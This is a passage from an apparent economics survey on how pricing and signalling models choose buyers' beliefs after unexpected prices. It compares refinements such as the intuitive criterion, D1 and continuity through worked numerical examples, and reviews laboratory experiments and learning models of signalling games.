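In one of Banchio and Yang's examples, half of buyers value the first unit at 2 and the second at 1, and the other half value them at 1 and 2. A seller who posts a price of 2 in both periods earns 2 per buyer on average. Suppose the seller instead asks 2 first, then 1 after a purchase and 2 after a refusal. Buyers who value the first unit at 2 buy both units and pay 3. The others buy only the second and pay 2, so the seller earns 2.50 on average. Each second-period price is optimal given what the seller has learned, and no buyer can gain by acting differently.

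In a second example, the units are substitutes. Half of buyers value a unit at 1 in both periods and half value it at 2, but owning both units reduces their combined value by 1.50. Prices posted in advance earn at most 1. If the seller instead asks 1 first, then 0.50 after a purchase and 1 after a refusal, everyone buys the first unit. The second is then worth 0.50 to the higher-value buyers, who buy it, and nothing to the others. The seller earns 1 + ½ × 0.50 = 1.25. If a buyer unexpectedly refuses the first offer, the seller assumes that the buyer's value is 1 and asks 1. PBE-★ requires this belief, so the extra revenue does not depend on attributing the refusal to the wrong type.

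### Other substitutes for commitment

In longer games, equilibrium revenue also depends heavily on the refinement. In *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017) show that almost any revenue is possible in equilibrium when a seller without commitment faces one buyer repeatedly. Only an equilibrium with zero revenue survives their refinements.

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) trust that prediction less. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, they call the refinements "ad hoc" and add to the model some naive buyers, who buy whenever the price is no higher than their value. The zero-revenue equilibrium then disappears. They find other equilibria in which the seller earns a substantial share of the revenue possible with commitment, even if naive buyers are very rare. These high-revenue equilibria also exist without naive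 buyers, but Immorlica and colleagues' refinements would rule them out. A refinement can therefore discard an equilibrium that a small and realistic change to the model would support.

In Banchio and Yang's second example, however, naive buyers would have the opposite effect. Those with v₁ below 1.50 would refuse the first offer, so refusal would be on path. By Bayes' rule, the seller would then have to attribute any refusal to these buyers, however few they were, and would ask 1. The equilibrium that earned 2.50 would therefore fail even without a refinement.

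Some market features can partly replace commitment without relying on an off-path belief. When several buyers face one common price, Immorlica and colleagues find an equilibrium that survives their refinements and in which the seller earns a constant fraction of the revenue available with commitment. The seller still learns from purchases but cannot set a separate price for each buyer who reveals a high value.

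Ekmekci and colleagues study an employer with many workers who can all see whether it keeps its promises. If it exploits one worker who has revealed a high ability, the others stop revealing theirs, so the employer has a reason to keep paying what it promised. This works only if some workers always have something left to reveal, and in the best scheme they come forward gradually.

Selling many different goods can also help the seller. In *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026), a buyer's values for the goods are independent, so the seller can predict her value for the whole bundle much more accurately than for any single good. If the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the players' patience, revenue per good approaches the average value of a good, and the buyer keeps almost none of the surplus.

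## How other pricing models choose beliefs after a deviation

Like Banchio and Yang, other economists who model pricing must choose what players believe after a deviation, and their choices differ widely. The examples below apply each model to illustrative numbers to show which results would change under another belief.

### An entrant who may reconsider

A monopolist may keep its price low to convince potential rivals that they could not compete, a practice called limit pricing. In *Dynamic Limit Pricing*, Toxvaerd (2016) studies an incumbent whose costs are either low or high. A potential entrant knows how likely each is, but not which is true. In each period it sees the incumbent's price and decides whether to pay a one-off fee to enter. Entry is worthwhile only against a high-cost incumbent, so a low price is the favourable signal in this model.

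Until the two types separate, the entrant attributes any price above the efficient firm's equilibrium price to an inefficient firm. After they separate, Toxvaerd uses anchored D1, a version of D1 that compares a deviation with what each type would earn if everyone knew its costs. An efficient firm that charges its monopoly price and faces no entry cannot do better, but an inefficient firm that has passed for an efficient one would gain by returning to its own, higher monopoly price if the entrant overlooked the change. The entrant therefore treats such a change as a sign of inefficiency and enters.

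The outcome depends on whether an inefficient firm would rather reveal itself or copy the efficient firm's monopoly price for ever. It prefers to reveal itself if

π(own monopoly price) + δD/(1 − δ) ≥ π(efficient firm's monopoly price)/(1 − δ)

where π is the inefficient firm's profit in one period without entry, D is its profit per period after entry, and δ is the weight on the next period. Suppose that a price of p sells 10 − p units, that the efficient firm has no costs and so has a monopoly price of 5, and that δ is 0.9.

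| Inefficient firm's unit cost | Its own monopoly price | Profit at that price | Profit at 5 | Profit after entry (assumed) | Total from revealing itself | Total from copying for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 13 | −50 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 61 | 150 |

The first row belongs to what Toxvaerd calls the monopoly price regime. Each type charges its own monopoly price from the start, and the entrant enters only against the inefficient type. Without a refinement, there may also be limit-price equilibria. For example, an entrant who took a price of 5 as a sign of inefficiency could lead the efficient firm to lower its price to 4. Toxvaerd's tests remove these equilibria.

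But separation at monopoly prices works only because the entrant can change its mind. Under the "never dissuaded once convinced" rule, the inefficient firm could charge 5 once, lose 5, and then charge 8 for ever without facing entry. It would earn −5 + 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 31, more than the 13 it would earn by revealing itself, so it would copy the efficient firm.

The second row covers the limit price regime, where pooling and separating equilibria can both exist. Both types can charge 5 for any number of periods if entry is unprofitable against an average incumbent. They can also separate in any period if the efficient firm cuts its price so far that the inefficient firm doesn't gain by copying it. In the example, copying must leave the inefficient firm with a profit of 16 − 9 × (15 − 5) = −74 in that period. This requires a price of about −3.49, so the efficient firm would have to pay customers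 to take the product.

Toxvaerd's tests do not determine whether or when the types separate. Toxvaerd notes that applying the stricter standard D1 test before the types separate would rule out the equilibria with delayed entry.

Toxvaerd also finds that when the discount factor δ is high enough, no price can deter entry, whatever the entrant believes. Suppose entry costs 20 and earns 1 per period against an efficient incumbent. If δ is 0.9, those earnings are worth 10, so an entrant that is certain the incumbent is efficient stays out. If δ is 0.96, they are worth 25, so it enters even with that belief.

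*Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Toxvaerd 2010), an earlier version of the paper, compares support restrictions with belief resetting. Under support restrictions, a firm never needs to signal twice. Belief resetting treats observers as if they returned to their prior, so a firm may have to signal repeatedly. Toxvaerd objects that, in both approaches, observers do not ask why a firm deviated.

### A regulator who never reconsiders

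In Starkov's model of the App Store, the firm wants the regulator to think it faces strong competition, because the regulator is then less likely to fine it. Once the regulator is certain of the firm's type, it stays certain. Under this assumption, the weak type, a firm with market power, reveals itself gradually. It keeps its price low for a while and then raises it at a random time.

The firm randomises only if both prices are equally profitable after expected fines. Suppose a firm with market power sells 1 − a/2 units at price a. It earns 0.50 per period at its best price, 1, and 0.42 at a price of 0.60. It is indifferent if raising the price adds 0.08 to its expected fines, for instance from 0.02 to 0.10. As more of these firms raise their price, the regulator becomes more confident that those still charging the low price lack market power. If expected fines at the low price fall to 0.01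 while those at the high price stay at 0.10, the low price has to drop to about 0.58 to keep the remaining firms indifferent.

With more than two types, the regulator learns much less. Suppose competition is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong. A long record of low prices can make the regulator almost certain that competition is not weak, but the regulator will always consider moderate and strong competition equally likely. Starkov therefore warns that one can wrongly conclude from two-type models that observers eventually learn everything.

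These conclusions hold in every equilibrium that satisfies the rule, so a further refinement would not overturn them. Dropping the rule would overturn them, as in the models by Kaya and by Roddie that Starkov cites, where types separate at once. Starkov also describes the form of informative equilibria but does not prove that they always exist. In a labour-market version where firms make private wage offers, only pooling equilibria exist.

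### Buyers who have heard other opinions

Buyers may know something about quality before they see the price. In *Is More Precise Word of Mouth Better for a High Quality Firm?* (Foroughifar and Soberman, 2022), each consumer hears one opinion from a third party, such as a friend or an online reviewer. Half of the opinions are worthless, and only some consumers can tell which.

After an unexpected price, consumers apply the intuitive criterion. If the criterion does not single out one type, they ignore the price and rely on the opinion they heard. This fallback assumption is a form of passive beliefs for buyers with private information.

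This belief rule selects the common price that is best for the good firm. At any other common price, the good firm could switch to the price it prefers, and consumers would either keep their beliefs about its quality or take the switch as a sign of high quality. The bad firm may prefer a lower price that sells to everybody, but only a bad firm would gain from that price, so consumers would recognise that the firm charging it is bad.

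Foroughifar and Soberman find that more precise opinions can hurt a good firm. Suppose a good product is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0.10, both are equally likely, and production costs nothing. To simplify, suppose also that no consumer can tell which opinions are worthless, so all consumers give their own opinion the same average probability of being right.

| Chance that an opinion is right | Common price | Good firm's profit | Bad firm's profit |
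|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 65% | 0.685 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

While opinions are imprecise, the firm sells to everyone, but it has to cut its price as they become more precise because consumers who heard a bad opinion take it more seriously. Once opinions are precise enough, the good firm does better by charging more and selling only to consumers who heard a good opinion.

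Under the zero belief, any common price from 0.10 to 0.73 would be an equilibrium when opinions are right 70% of the time, and the intuitive criterion alone would not remove any of these prices. Both firms could also charge 0.30 and earn 0.30 at every level of precision in the table, so better word of mouth would not change either firm's profit.

The added assumption can leave the model without a pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose a bad product is worth 0.30 and opinions are right 75% of the time. The good firm's best price is 0.825, but a bad firm earns only 0.21 at that price, so it would instead charge 0.30 and sell to everyone. At any lower common price, the good firm would switch to 0.825. Foroughifar and Soberman acknowledge that pooling can fail in this way when bad products are valuable enough. Under the zero belief, every common price from 0.30 to 0.475 would still be an equilibrium.

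Their finding that the two types never choose different prices does not depend on off-path beliefs. If the types chose different prices, consumers would know the quality from the price, and the bad firm would copy the higher price. The argument assumes pure strategies and consumers who buy when indifferent, so it does not cover equilibria like the one in which H sells 40% of the time.

### Consumers who ignore the surprise

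In *Contesting fake news*, consumers have passive beliefs after every deviation. Two firms know the quality of both products. Each can spend money on information that makes a public ranking of the products more accurate, or on misinformation that makes it less accurate. Consumers see the ranking and the combined amount of information, but not what each firm contributed. The firms then set their prices.

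A short calculation shows why the combined amount reveals nothing about quality in equilibrium. Let P¹(r) and P²(r) be the revenues of the first-ranked and second-ranked firms when the combined amount is r. More information raises a firm's revenue in either position and also changes its chance of ranking first. Any increase in one firm's chance is a decrease in the other's, so these effects cancel when the two firms' conditions for a best choice are added together. If releasing an amount ρ costs δρ²/2, where δ now measures the cost of information, the sum is

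P¹′(r) + P²′(r) = δr

Quality does not appear in this equation, so r is the same for every pair of products. If r is 10, two similar firms might each contribute 5, while a much better firm might contribute 13 and its rival −3. The negative contribution is the "fake news" of the title. The weaker firm supplies it when consumers differ enough in how much they value quality.

With other cost functions, consumers could learn something from r. For instance, if marginal cost rose with the square of each contribution, unequal contributions would be more expensive and r would be smaller. A low total would then suggest that the two products differ a lot in quality.

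Even with quadratic costs, the equation depends on passive beliefs, because it assumes that a firm can change r slightly without changing what consumers think about quality. Consumers must still use r to judge how much to trust the ranking, or releasing more information would not let firms charge more. If consumers instead took any unexpected total as proof that the two products were equally good, the firms would compete on price until neither made a profit. To avoid that outcome, firms could keep to any of many totals, including ones that do not satisfy the equation.

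### When a cent should not change much

Online shoppers usually see a product's reviews and current price, but not what the reviewers paid. A firm with a good product might therefore charge less than shoppers would pay, to get better reviews. Aleksenko and Kohlhepp (2025), in *Reputational Underpricing*, ask when this is worthwhile. In their model, only good products receive good reviews, so a single good review proves that the product is good. Buyers are more likely to leave a good review if the price was low.

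Aleksenko and Kohlhepp look for Markov perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which prices and beliefs depend on the past only through the firm's reputation, the probability that the public assigns to high quality. Pessimistic beliefs support a continuum of pooling prices in their model too. They note that the intuitive criterion and D1 do not narrow this set, because both types can have the same preferences over prices. D1 rejected every pool in the one-price example only because H had the higher production cost. If both types had the same cost, it would reject none.

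Their solution is a continuity refinement, which requires the quality consumers expect to be a continuous function of the price. They argue that shoppers would not expect a product priced at $99.99 to differ significantly in quality from one priced at $100.

In the one-price example, continuity leaves only the pooling price of 7. If both types ask 6, the buyer values the unit at 7. At a slightly higher price she must still value it at almost 7, so she accepts, and both types raise their price. Passive beliefs gave the same answer, but continuity allows the buyer to be very pessimistic just a cent away from the expected price. Her valuation could fall continuously from 7 at a price of 6 to 4 at a price of 6.01. A seller would then gain only a fraction of a cent by deviating.

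If prices must be in whole cents, continuity rules out nothing, because there are no prices in between. The modeller would have to limit how fast the valuation can fall. For example, if it could fall by at most 50 cents for each extra cent on the price, pooling prices from 6.50 to 7 would survive.

Whether a good firm underprices depends mainly on how much buyers' tastes vary. Suppose a good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0.50, and the public is almost sure the product is bad. The firm can charge 0.50, or give the product away to get more reviews. A good review would let it charge 1 from then on. In the example below, tastes follow a normal distribution, buyers of a good product leave a review when their taste for it exceeds the price, and the firm's discount rate is a tenth of the rate at which customers arrive.

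| Standard deviation of tastes | Buyers who leave a review at 0.50 | Buyers who leave a review at 0 | Future gain from charging 0 | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.6% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a good firm gives the product away until it gets a review, and a bad firm charges 0.50. Once the firm's reputation is high enough, both types charge the full expected value. In the second row, a review will probably come soon anyway, so in the only equilibrium both types charge the full expected value at every reputation.

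Aleksenko and Kohlhepp point out that the condition under which underpricing must occur does not depend on the continuity refinement. This is because both prices compared in the table are low enough that consumers accept them regardless of their beliefs about quality. The equilibrium in the second row is unique only with the refinement, since pessimistic beliefs could otherwise keep both types' prices below the full value.

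Their advice to platforms also depends on continuity. They recommend keeping past prices hidden, because publishing them would remove the motive to underprice and leave consumers with no surplus. Without continuity, consumers might keep some surplus even if past prices were public.

### Beliefs about the next price

In *Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026), firms have no hidden quality, and a surprise changes what the buyer expects to pay. Infinitely many firms sell products that suit each buyer to a different degree. The buyer pays to inspect a product briefly, then decides whether to pay for a closer look or try another firm. A firm may announce a price at the first inspection, but the buyer is charged the price set at the second. The firm can raise its price between the two, a practice known as drip pricing, unless regulation forbids it.

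Zhang finds that prices are lower with regulation. If each inspection reveals a value evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the inspections cost 0.05 and 0.10, Zhang's formulas give a price of about 0.31 with regulation and 0.65 without it. Firms that can raise their price late take advantage of the fact that buyers who have already paid for a closer look are less likely to leave over a high price.

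For the unregulated market, Zhang first assumes that a buyer who sees an unexpected announcement expects an infinite final price. This assumption is harder to defend than an extreme belief about quality. A buyer who cannot observe quality may believe anything about it after an unexpected announcement, but should expect the firm's next move to be one the firm would want to make. No firm would want to charge an infinite price to a buyer who is ready to buy.

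Zhang then shows that the same result holds under a much milder assumption, that buyers expect a final price at least as high as before (0.65 or more in the example). No more buyers than before then take a closer look, so the firm gains nothing by deviating. Buyers who simply ignore the announcement and still expect 0.65 satisfy this assumption. The result would fail only if some announcement made buyers expect a lower price, because a firm could then use it to attract them and charge more later.

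In the regulated market, Zhang assumes that buyers who see an unexpected price expect to pay exactly that price. Mild pessimism is not enough here, as the example shows if a firm announces 0.50 instead of 0.31:

| Final price that buyers expect | Firm's revenue per 100 visitors |
|---|---|
| 0.31, after the usual announcement of 0.31 | 8.5 |
| 0.32, after an announcement of 0.50 | 9.6 |
| 0.50, after an announcement of 0.50 | 6.4 |

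If buyers expect only a slight increase, many of them pay for a closer look, and the firm then charges 0.50. If they expect 0.50 from the start, the deviation is unprofitable. Expecting 0.50 is also the accurate belief, because a firm facing these buyers would like to charge about 0.53 but regulation caps the price at 0.50.

### The models compared

| Model | Belief after a surprise | How far the result depends on it |
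|---|---|---|
| Toxvaerd | A high price comes from an inefficient firm, even after the types have separated | Separation at monopoly prices needs an entrant who can reconsider; the failure to deter very patient entrants holds under any belief |
| Starkov | Types once ruled out stay ruled out | Fully: without the rule, types can separate at once |
| Foroughifar and Soberman | The only type that could gain, if there is one; otherwise consumers rely on the opinion they heard | The effect of precision on profit depends on it; the absence of pure separating equilibria does not |
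| *Contesting fake news* | Consumers keep their prior | The fixed amount of information depends on it |
| Aleksenko and Kohlhepp | Expected quality changes continuously with price | Uniqueness depends on it; the condition for unavoidable underpricing does not |
| Zhang, without regulation | An infinite final price, later relaxed to one at least as high as before | Mild pessimism is enough |
| Zhang, with regulation | The final price equals the announced one | Mild pessimism is not enough |

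## What experiments and learning models say about beliefs after a deviation

A modeller can defend almost any belief about an unexpected price by argument alone. Laboratory experiments show how people respond to unusual signals when money is at stake. Learning models describe the beliefs people would hold after playing many times and remembering the results.

### Do people play the more refined equilibrium?

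*An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter 1990) tested six refinements in 13 sessions with students and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, six people formed three random, anonymous pairs. The sender learned which of two equally likely types they were and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose one of three replies. Most games lasted ten periods, and people earned about $20 in two hours.

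Six of the games each had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed a particular test. The table shows how often a pair's message and reply matched each equilibrium in periods 6 to 10. Universal divinity works like D1 when there are two types.

| Test that only the refined equilibrium passes | Payoffs to the two sender types, refined | Payoffs, less refined | Play matching refined | Less refined | Neither |
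|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 1 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The tests get stricter down the table, and the refined equilibrium in each row passes all six. But its share of play ranges from 20% to 73%, so no refinement predicted well in every game.

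The senders' payoffs explain part of this pattern. In the first and last rows, both types earn more in the refined equilibrium, which was far more common. In the universal divinity game, both types earn more in the less refined equilibrium, which is therefore the undefeated one, and the two equilibria were about equally common. One session of that game continued for 20 periods, and in its second half 47% of play was in the less refined equilibrium and 23% in the refined one. This is weak evidence against D1 because it comes from only 30 plays.

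Senders also pooled less than the theory predicts. Banks and colleagues found that each type tended to send the message from the equilibrium that gave it the higher payoff, so the two types often sent different messages.

### What a reply reveals about a belief

In the intuitive criterion game, the less refined equilibrium survives only if receivers would punish one particular message. Punishing is the best reply only if the receiver believes the sender is the first type with probability greater than two thirds, but the criterion requires that probability to be zero.

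In periods 6 to 10, senders used the message 65 times and receivers punished it twice. This is good evidence that receivers didn't hold the pessimistic belief. But the reply they nearly always chose is best whenever the probability they assign to the first type is at most two thirds, so it is consistent with both the criterion's belief and the prior of one half.

The first type sent 20 of the 65 messages, so an accurate belief would have given that type a probability of 31%. The belief the criterion requires would therefore have been wrong, yet receivers played as the criterion predicts. To play this way, they needed only to remember who had sent the message before. Banks and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed, but suggested that later experiments should.

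By then, senders chose the message in 65 of 90 cases, so it was also no surprise. When nobody sends a signal, experimenters can learn what people think of it only by asking them directly or by asking them in advance how they would reply.

### How buyers could learn to be pessimistic

Brandts and Holt had already tested the breakfast game and also saw the types behave differently. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they then varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which one was more refined. The refined equilibrium was more common with some payoffs, and the less refined one with others.

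Their explanation is that early play shapes beliefs, which can then lead people to the less refined equilibrium. An invented history of the one-price example, where H's unit is worth 10 to the buyer and L's is worth 4, shows how this could happen:

1. At first, H sellers ask 6 because their costs are higher, and L sellers ask 5.
2. Buyers discover that units priced at 5 are bad and stop buying them.
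3. L sellers switch to 6. The average unit at that price is now worth 7, so buyers still accept.
4. Nobody asks 5 any more, and buyers remember it as the price of bad units.

In this story, the buyers' belief about 5 was accurate when they formed it. It persisted after the facts changed because no seller gave them a reason to revise it.

*Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games* (Anderson and Camerer, 2000) tested the explanation on Brandts and Holt's data. The explanation correctly predicted the direction in which people switched between strategies, but not how quickly. A model that combines beliefs with a tendency to repeat choices that paid well predicted the speed better.

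### Limit pricing in the laboratory

The experiments closest to price signalling concern limit pricing by a monopolist with high or low costs. Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, found that monopolists began by maximising immediate profit, as if there were no potential entrant. They then tried to pool, and separated only if no pooling equilibrium existed. In games with both kinds of equilibrium, the history of play determined which emerged.

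In a companion experiment, *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, some choices were dominated for high-cost monopolists, meaning that another choice was better for them whatever the entrant did. An entrant who saw such a choice should have concluded that the monopolist's costs were low. The intuitive criterion assumes that entrants draw this conclusion, however hard it is to see.

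High-cost monopolists never made the dominated choices, but play was more likely to reach the separating equilibrium, and limit pricing developed faster, when the other players could easily see that the choices were dominated. Learning from experience alone does not explain this difference. Cooper and colleagues could match the data only with a learning model in which some players recognise dominated choices and work out what they imply. Similarly, a warranty that no bad seller could afford may not convince buyers who don't know what repairs cost.

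Other experiments have found pooling where the usual refinements predict separation. Schmidt and Buell (2017), in *Experimental Evidence of Pooling Outcomes Under Information Asymmetry*, studied operational decisions that can signal a firm's prospects to outsiders such as investors and customers. In such cases, the usual refinements leave only the equilibrium in which the better firm spends just enough to set itself apart. The undefeated test can also allow pooling if both types earn more that way.

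In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* (1998), firms knew more than investors and could burn money to signal their value. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted behavior poorly when another sequential equilibrium would have made everyone better off. But its accuracy also depended on how much a valuable firm could earn by leaving that equilibrium and revealing its type. Investors based their bids mainly on the signals firms had sent in earlier rounds.

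### Threats that nobody tests

A pool can also last because sellers overestimate the threat. Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) studied this kind of error in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, with 604 students over 120 periods. Senders were Red or Blue with equal probability and chose In or Out. Red senders always did better with In, while Blue senders did so only if the receiver was more than 77% likely to give the favourable reply. Participants did not know each other's payoffs, and a sender who chose Out did not learn how the receiver would have replied to In.

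In one version, senders drew a new colour every period, so what they learned about the receivers' behaviour as Red senders could guide them when they were Blue. In the other, senders kept one colour throughout, so a Blue sender who stayed Out learned nothing about how receivers behaved.

By the end, receivers gave the favourable reply more than 95% of the time in both versions. Yet about half of the permanently Blue senders settled on Out, compared with slightly more than 30% of senders whose colour changed. Fudenberg and Vespa attribute some of that 30% to risk aversion. Almost all the permanently Blue senders who settled on Out had gathered very little evidence.

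In this experiment, the senders rather than the receivers held false beliefs. Similarly, a seller who has never asked for more than 6 may wrongly fear that buyers would react badly to a higher price.

There is also field evidence that receivers can be less suspicious than theory assumes. For *Failure of Unravelling Theory*, Lane and Zhou (2022) sent 12,301 job applications, some without the applicant's degree result. Employers did not treat a missing result as proof of the worst possible one. But a missing result is a weaker test of pessimism than an unexpected price, because many honest applicants leave their results out and an employer may not notice the omission.

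### How experimentation limits beliefs

In *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He (2017) base beliefs about deviations on the experiments that senders make while they are still learning. In their first example, a sender can enter or stay out, and a receiver can welcome or reject anyone who enters.

| Sender's type | Enters and is welcome | Enters and meets rejection | Stays out |
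|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The types are equally likely, and the receiver prefers to welcome an entrant if the probability that it is the high type exceeds one third. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would believe that any entrant is the low type. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, since either type could gain from entering, but it fails D1.

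Suppose a high-type sender, a low-type sender and a receiver play repeatedly, and both senders start with the same uncertain beliefs about the receiver. The argument has three steps.

1. **The high type keeps entering for at least as long as the low type.** As long as both enter, they see the same replies and hold the same beliefs. Entering always pays the high type 1 more, so the high type cannot be the first to give up.
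2. **A patient high type tries many times.** A welcome would be worth 2 in every later period, so the more the high type cares about the future, the more rejections it accepts before giving up.
3. **The receiver notices who enters.** Once the high type has entered often enough, and the low type no more often, the receiver puts more than one third on the high type and starts to welcome entrants.

Patience is essential. With one set of starting beliefs that Fudenberg and He try, both types stay out for ever if they care only about the present. If they put a weight of at least 0.92 on the next period, the high type eventually enters and the receiver welcomes it.

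Fudenberg and He's general model has large populations of senders and receivers, with newcomers replacing those who leave. Players learn only from their own matches. Fudenberg and He call type θ′ more compatible with a signal than type θ″ if the signal is strictly the best one for θ′ whenever the receivers' behaviour makes it at least as good as any other for θ″.

This condition concerns a single round of the game, but it also determines which types experiment more. A patient sender values a signal for its immediate payoff and for what the sender might learn from it. The Gittins index combines these two values into one number, and the sender does best by always choosing the signal with the highest index. Fudenberg and He prove that when two types hold the same beliefs and the less compatible type ranks the signal first, the more compatible type does too. More compatible types therefore send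 the signal at least as often over their lifetimes.

If θ′ could also earn more from the signal than it earns in equilibrium, patient senders of that type try it often enough for most receivers to learn the pattern. The receivers' belief μ after the signal must then satisfy

μ(θ″) / μ(θ′) ≤ prior of θ″ / prior of θ′

In a pricing game with two types, this means that buyers must assign high quality at least its prior probability p, and so cannot assign it zero, after a price that is more compatible with H and could benefit H.

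The prior is always allowed, however, so an equilibrium fails this test only if carrying out the threat would be a mistake at the prior and at every belief that gives the compatible types more weight. In the breakfast game, surly strangers are more compatible with beer, so an onlooker who sees beer must believe the stranger is at least 90% likely to be surly. The onlooker therefore won't fight, so the equilibrium in which everybody eats quiche fails the test, even though it is undefeated.

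Fudenberg and He also change the payoffs so that an onlooker who held the prior belief would fight a beer drinker. Their first result then no longer rules out the quiche equilibrium, but a second one does. If receivers always give the same reply to each signal that senders use in equilibrium, and strictly prefer that reply, then after a deviation they must put zero weight on types that could not gain from it. The intuitive criterion requires the same belief, which here follows from the receivers' experience.

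Clark and Fudenberg's justified communication equilibrium adds cheap talk, so senders can make claims about their type that don't directly affect payoffs. Receivers initially trust these claims, and senders play many more times than receivers do. Senders thus actually send the speeches that Cho and Kreps imagined. The resulting refinement is close to D1, and the two coincide in games where all types rank the receiver's replies the same way. In the one-price example, at any price above 2, both types prefer that the buyer accept, so this refinement would reject the same pools as D1.

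### Which seller tries a higher price?

Without such claims, learning restricts beliefs in the one-price example much less. Suppose both types ask 6 and buyers always accept. The only other price available is 8, and new sellers don't know how buyers would react to it. A new seller assigns probability r to buyers always accepting 8 and probability 1 − r to their always refusing it, so one attempt shows which is true.

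If 8 works, either type earns 2 more in every period from then on. If it fails, L loses a sale worth 6, while H loses one worth only 4. With a weight of δ on the next period, trying 8 is worthwhile if

2r / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − r) × profit lost from one refusal

When δ is 0.9, H tries 8 if r is at least 16.7%, while L does so only if r is at least 23.1%. If sellers' opinions of r are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 83% of H sellers and 77% of L sellers try 8. The table repeats this invented example with other prices, each as the only alternative to 6.

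| Alternative price | H sellers who try it | L sellers who try it | Accurate belief in high quality | Value of the unit to the buyer | Buyer's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 56% | 45% | 55% | 7.30 | Accept |
| 8 | 83% | 77% | 52% | 7.12 | Refuse |
| 9 | 88% | 83% | 51% | 7.09 | Refuse |

H tries the higher price more often in every row, so buyers who learn from experience cannot stay certain that quality is low. But the probability they assign to high quality ends up only slightly above the prior, whereas under D1 they would be certain of high quality. If sellers were more patient, nearly all sellers of both types would try the higher price, and buyers' belief would move even closer to one half.

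If buyers drop the zero belief, the pool at 6 breaks down only when the alternative price is below 7. At 8 or 9, buyers can refuse even without a pessimistic belief, because an average unit isn't worth that much.

H's advantage does not depend on the invented opinions. Suppose buyers accept 6 with probability a and a higher price x with probability b. If L is willing to ask x, then bx is at least 6a, so b(x − 2) is greater than 4a and H strictly prefers x. The one exception is when buyers are certain to refuse both prices, which leaves both types indifferent. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) avoids this case by noting that Fudenberg and He's results still hold if the comparison covers only replies in which every action has positive probability.

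The argument is weaker when sellers can choose from many prices. Suppose they can ask 6, 6.50 or 9, and expect buyers to accept these prices 100%, 95% and 68% of the time.

| Price | L's expected profit | H's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 6.50 | 6.18 | 4.28 |
| 9 | 6.12 | 4.76 |

L prefers 6.50, but H prefers 9, so H is no longer more compatible with 6.50 than L is. Fudenberg and He's theorem therefore places no limit on what buyers may believe after seeing 6.50. It restricts beliefs only after the highest price on the list, which buyers would refuse at the prior anyway, so the pool at 6 passes the test.

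The theorem gives only a necessary condition, so learning might not lead to this pool even though it passes. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) gives sufficient conditions for a related model, in which players know enough about each other's payoffs to rule out dominated strategies. Buyers in the example refuse a price of 6.50 only if they put less than 5/12 probability on high quality, so L sellers would have to try that price more than 1.4 times as often as H sellers. This can happen if H sellers mostly experiment with higher prices, but then the pool depends on how sellers experiment rather than on the belief the modeller chooses.

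As long as a price of 6 always sells, neither type of seller could gain by cutting the price to 5, so the theorem allows buyers to hold the most pessimistic belief about a seller who does.

These results also assume that receivers learn the sender's type after every match, whatever they reply. A buyer who refuses a unit usually never learns whether it was good. Fudenberg and He note that many outcomes can persist if receivers care about the type but observe neither it nor their own payoff. In the price example, a buyer who refuses gets zero whatever the quality, so her payoff doesn't reveal it. If she always refuses 6.50, she could remain pessimistic even if most sellers asking that price had good units. If she bought once, she would lose 2.50 on a bad unit or gain 3.50 on a good one, and she could use what she learned in later purchases. A patient buyer with some doubt might try this, but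 one who was certain of low quality would expect to learn nothing from it.
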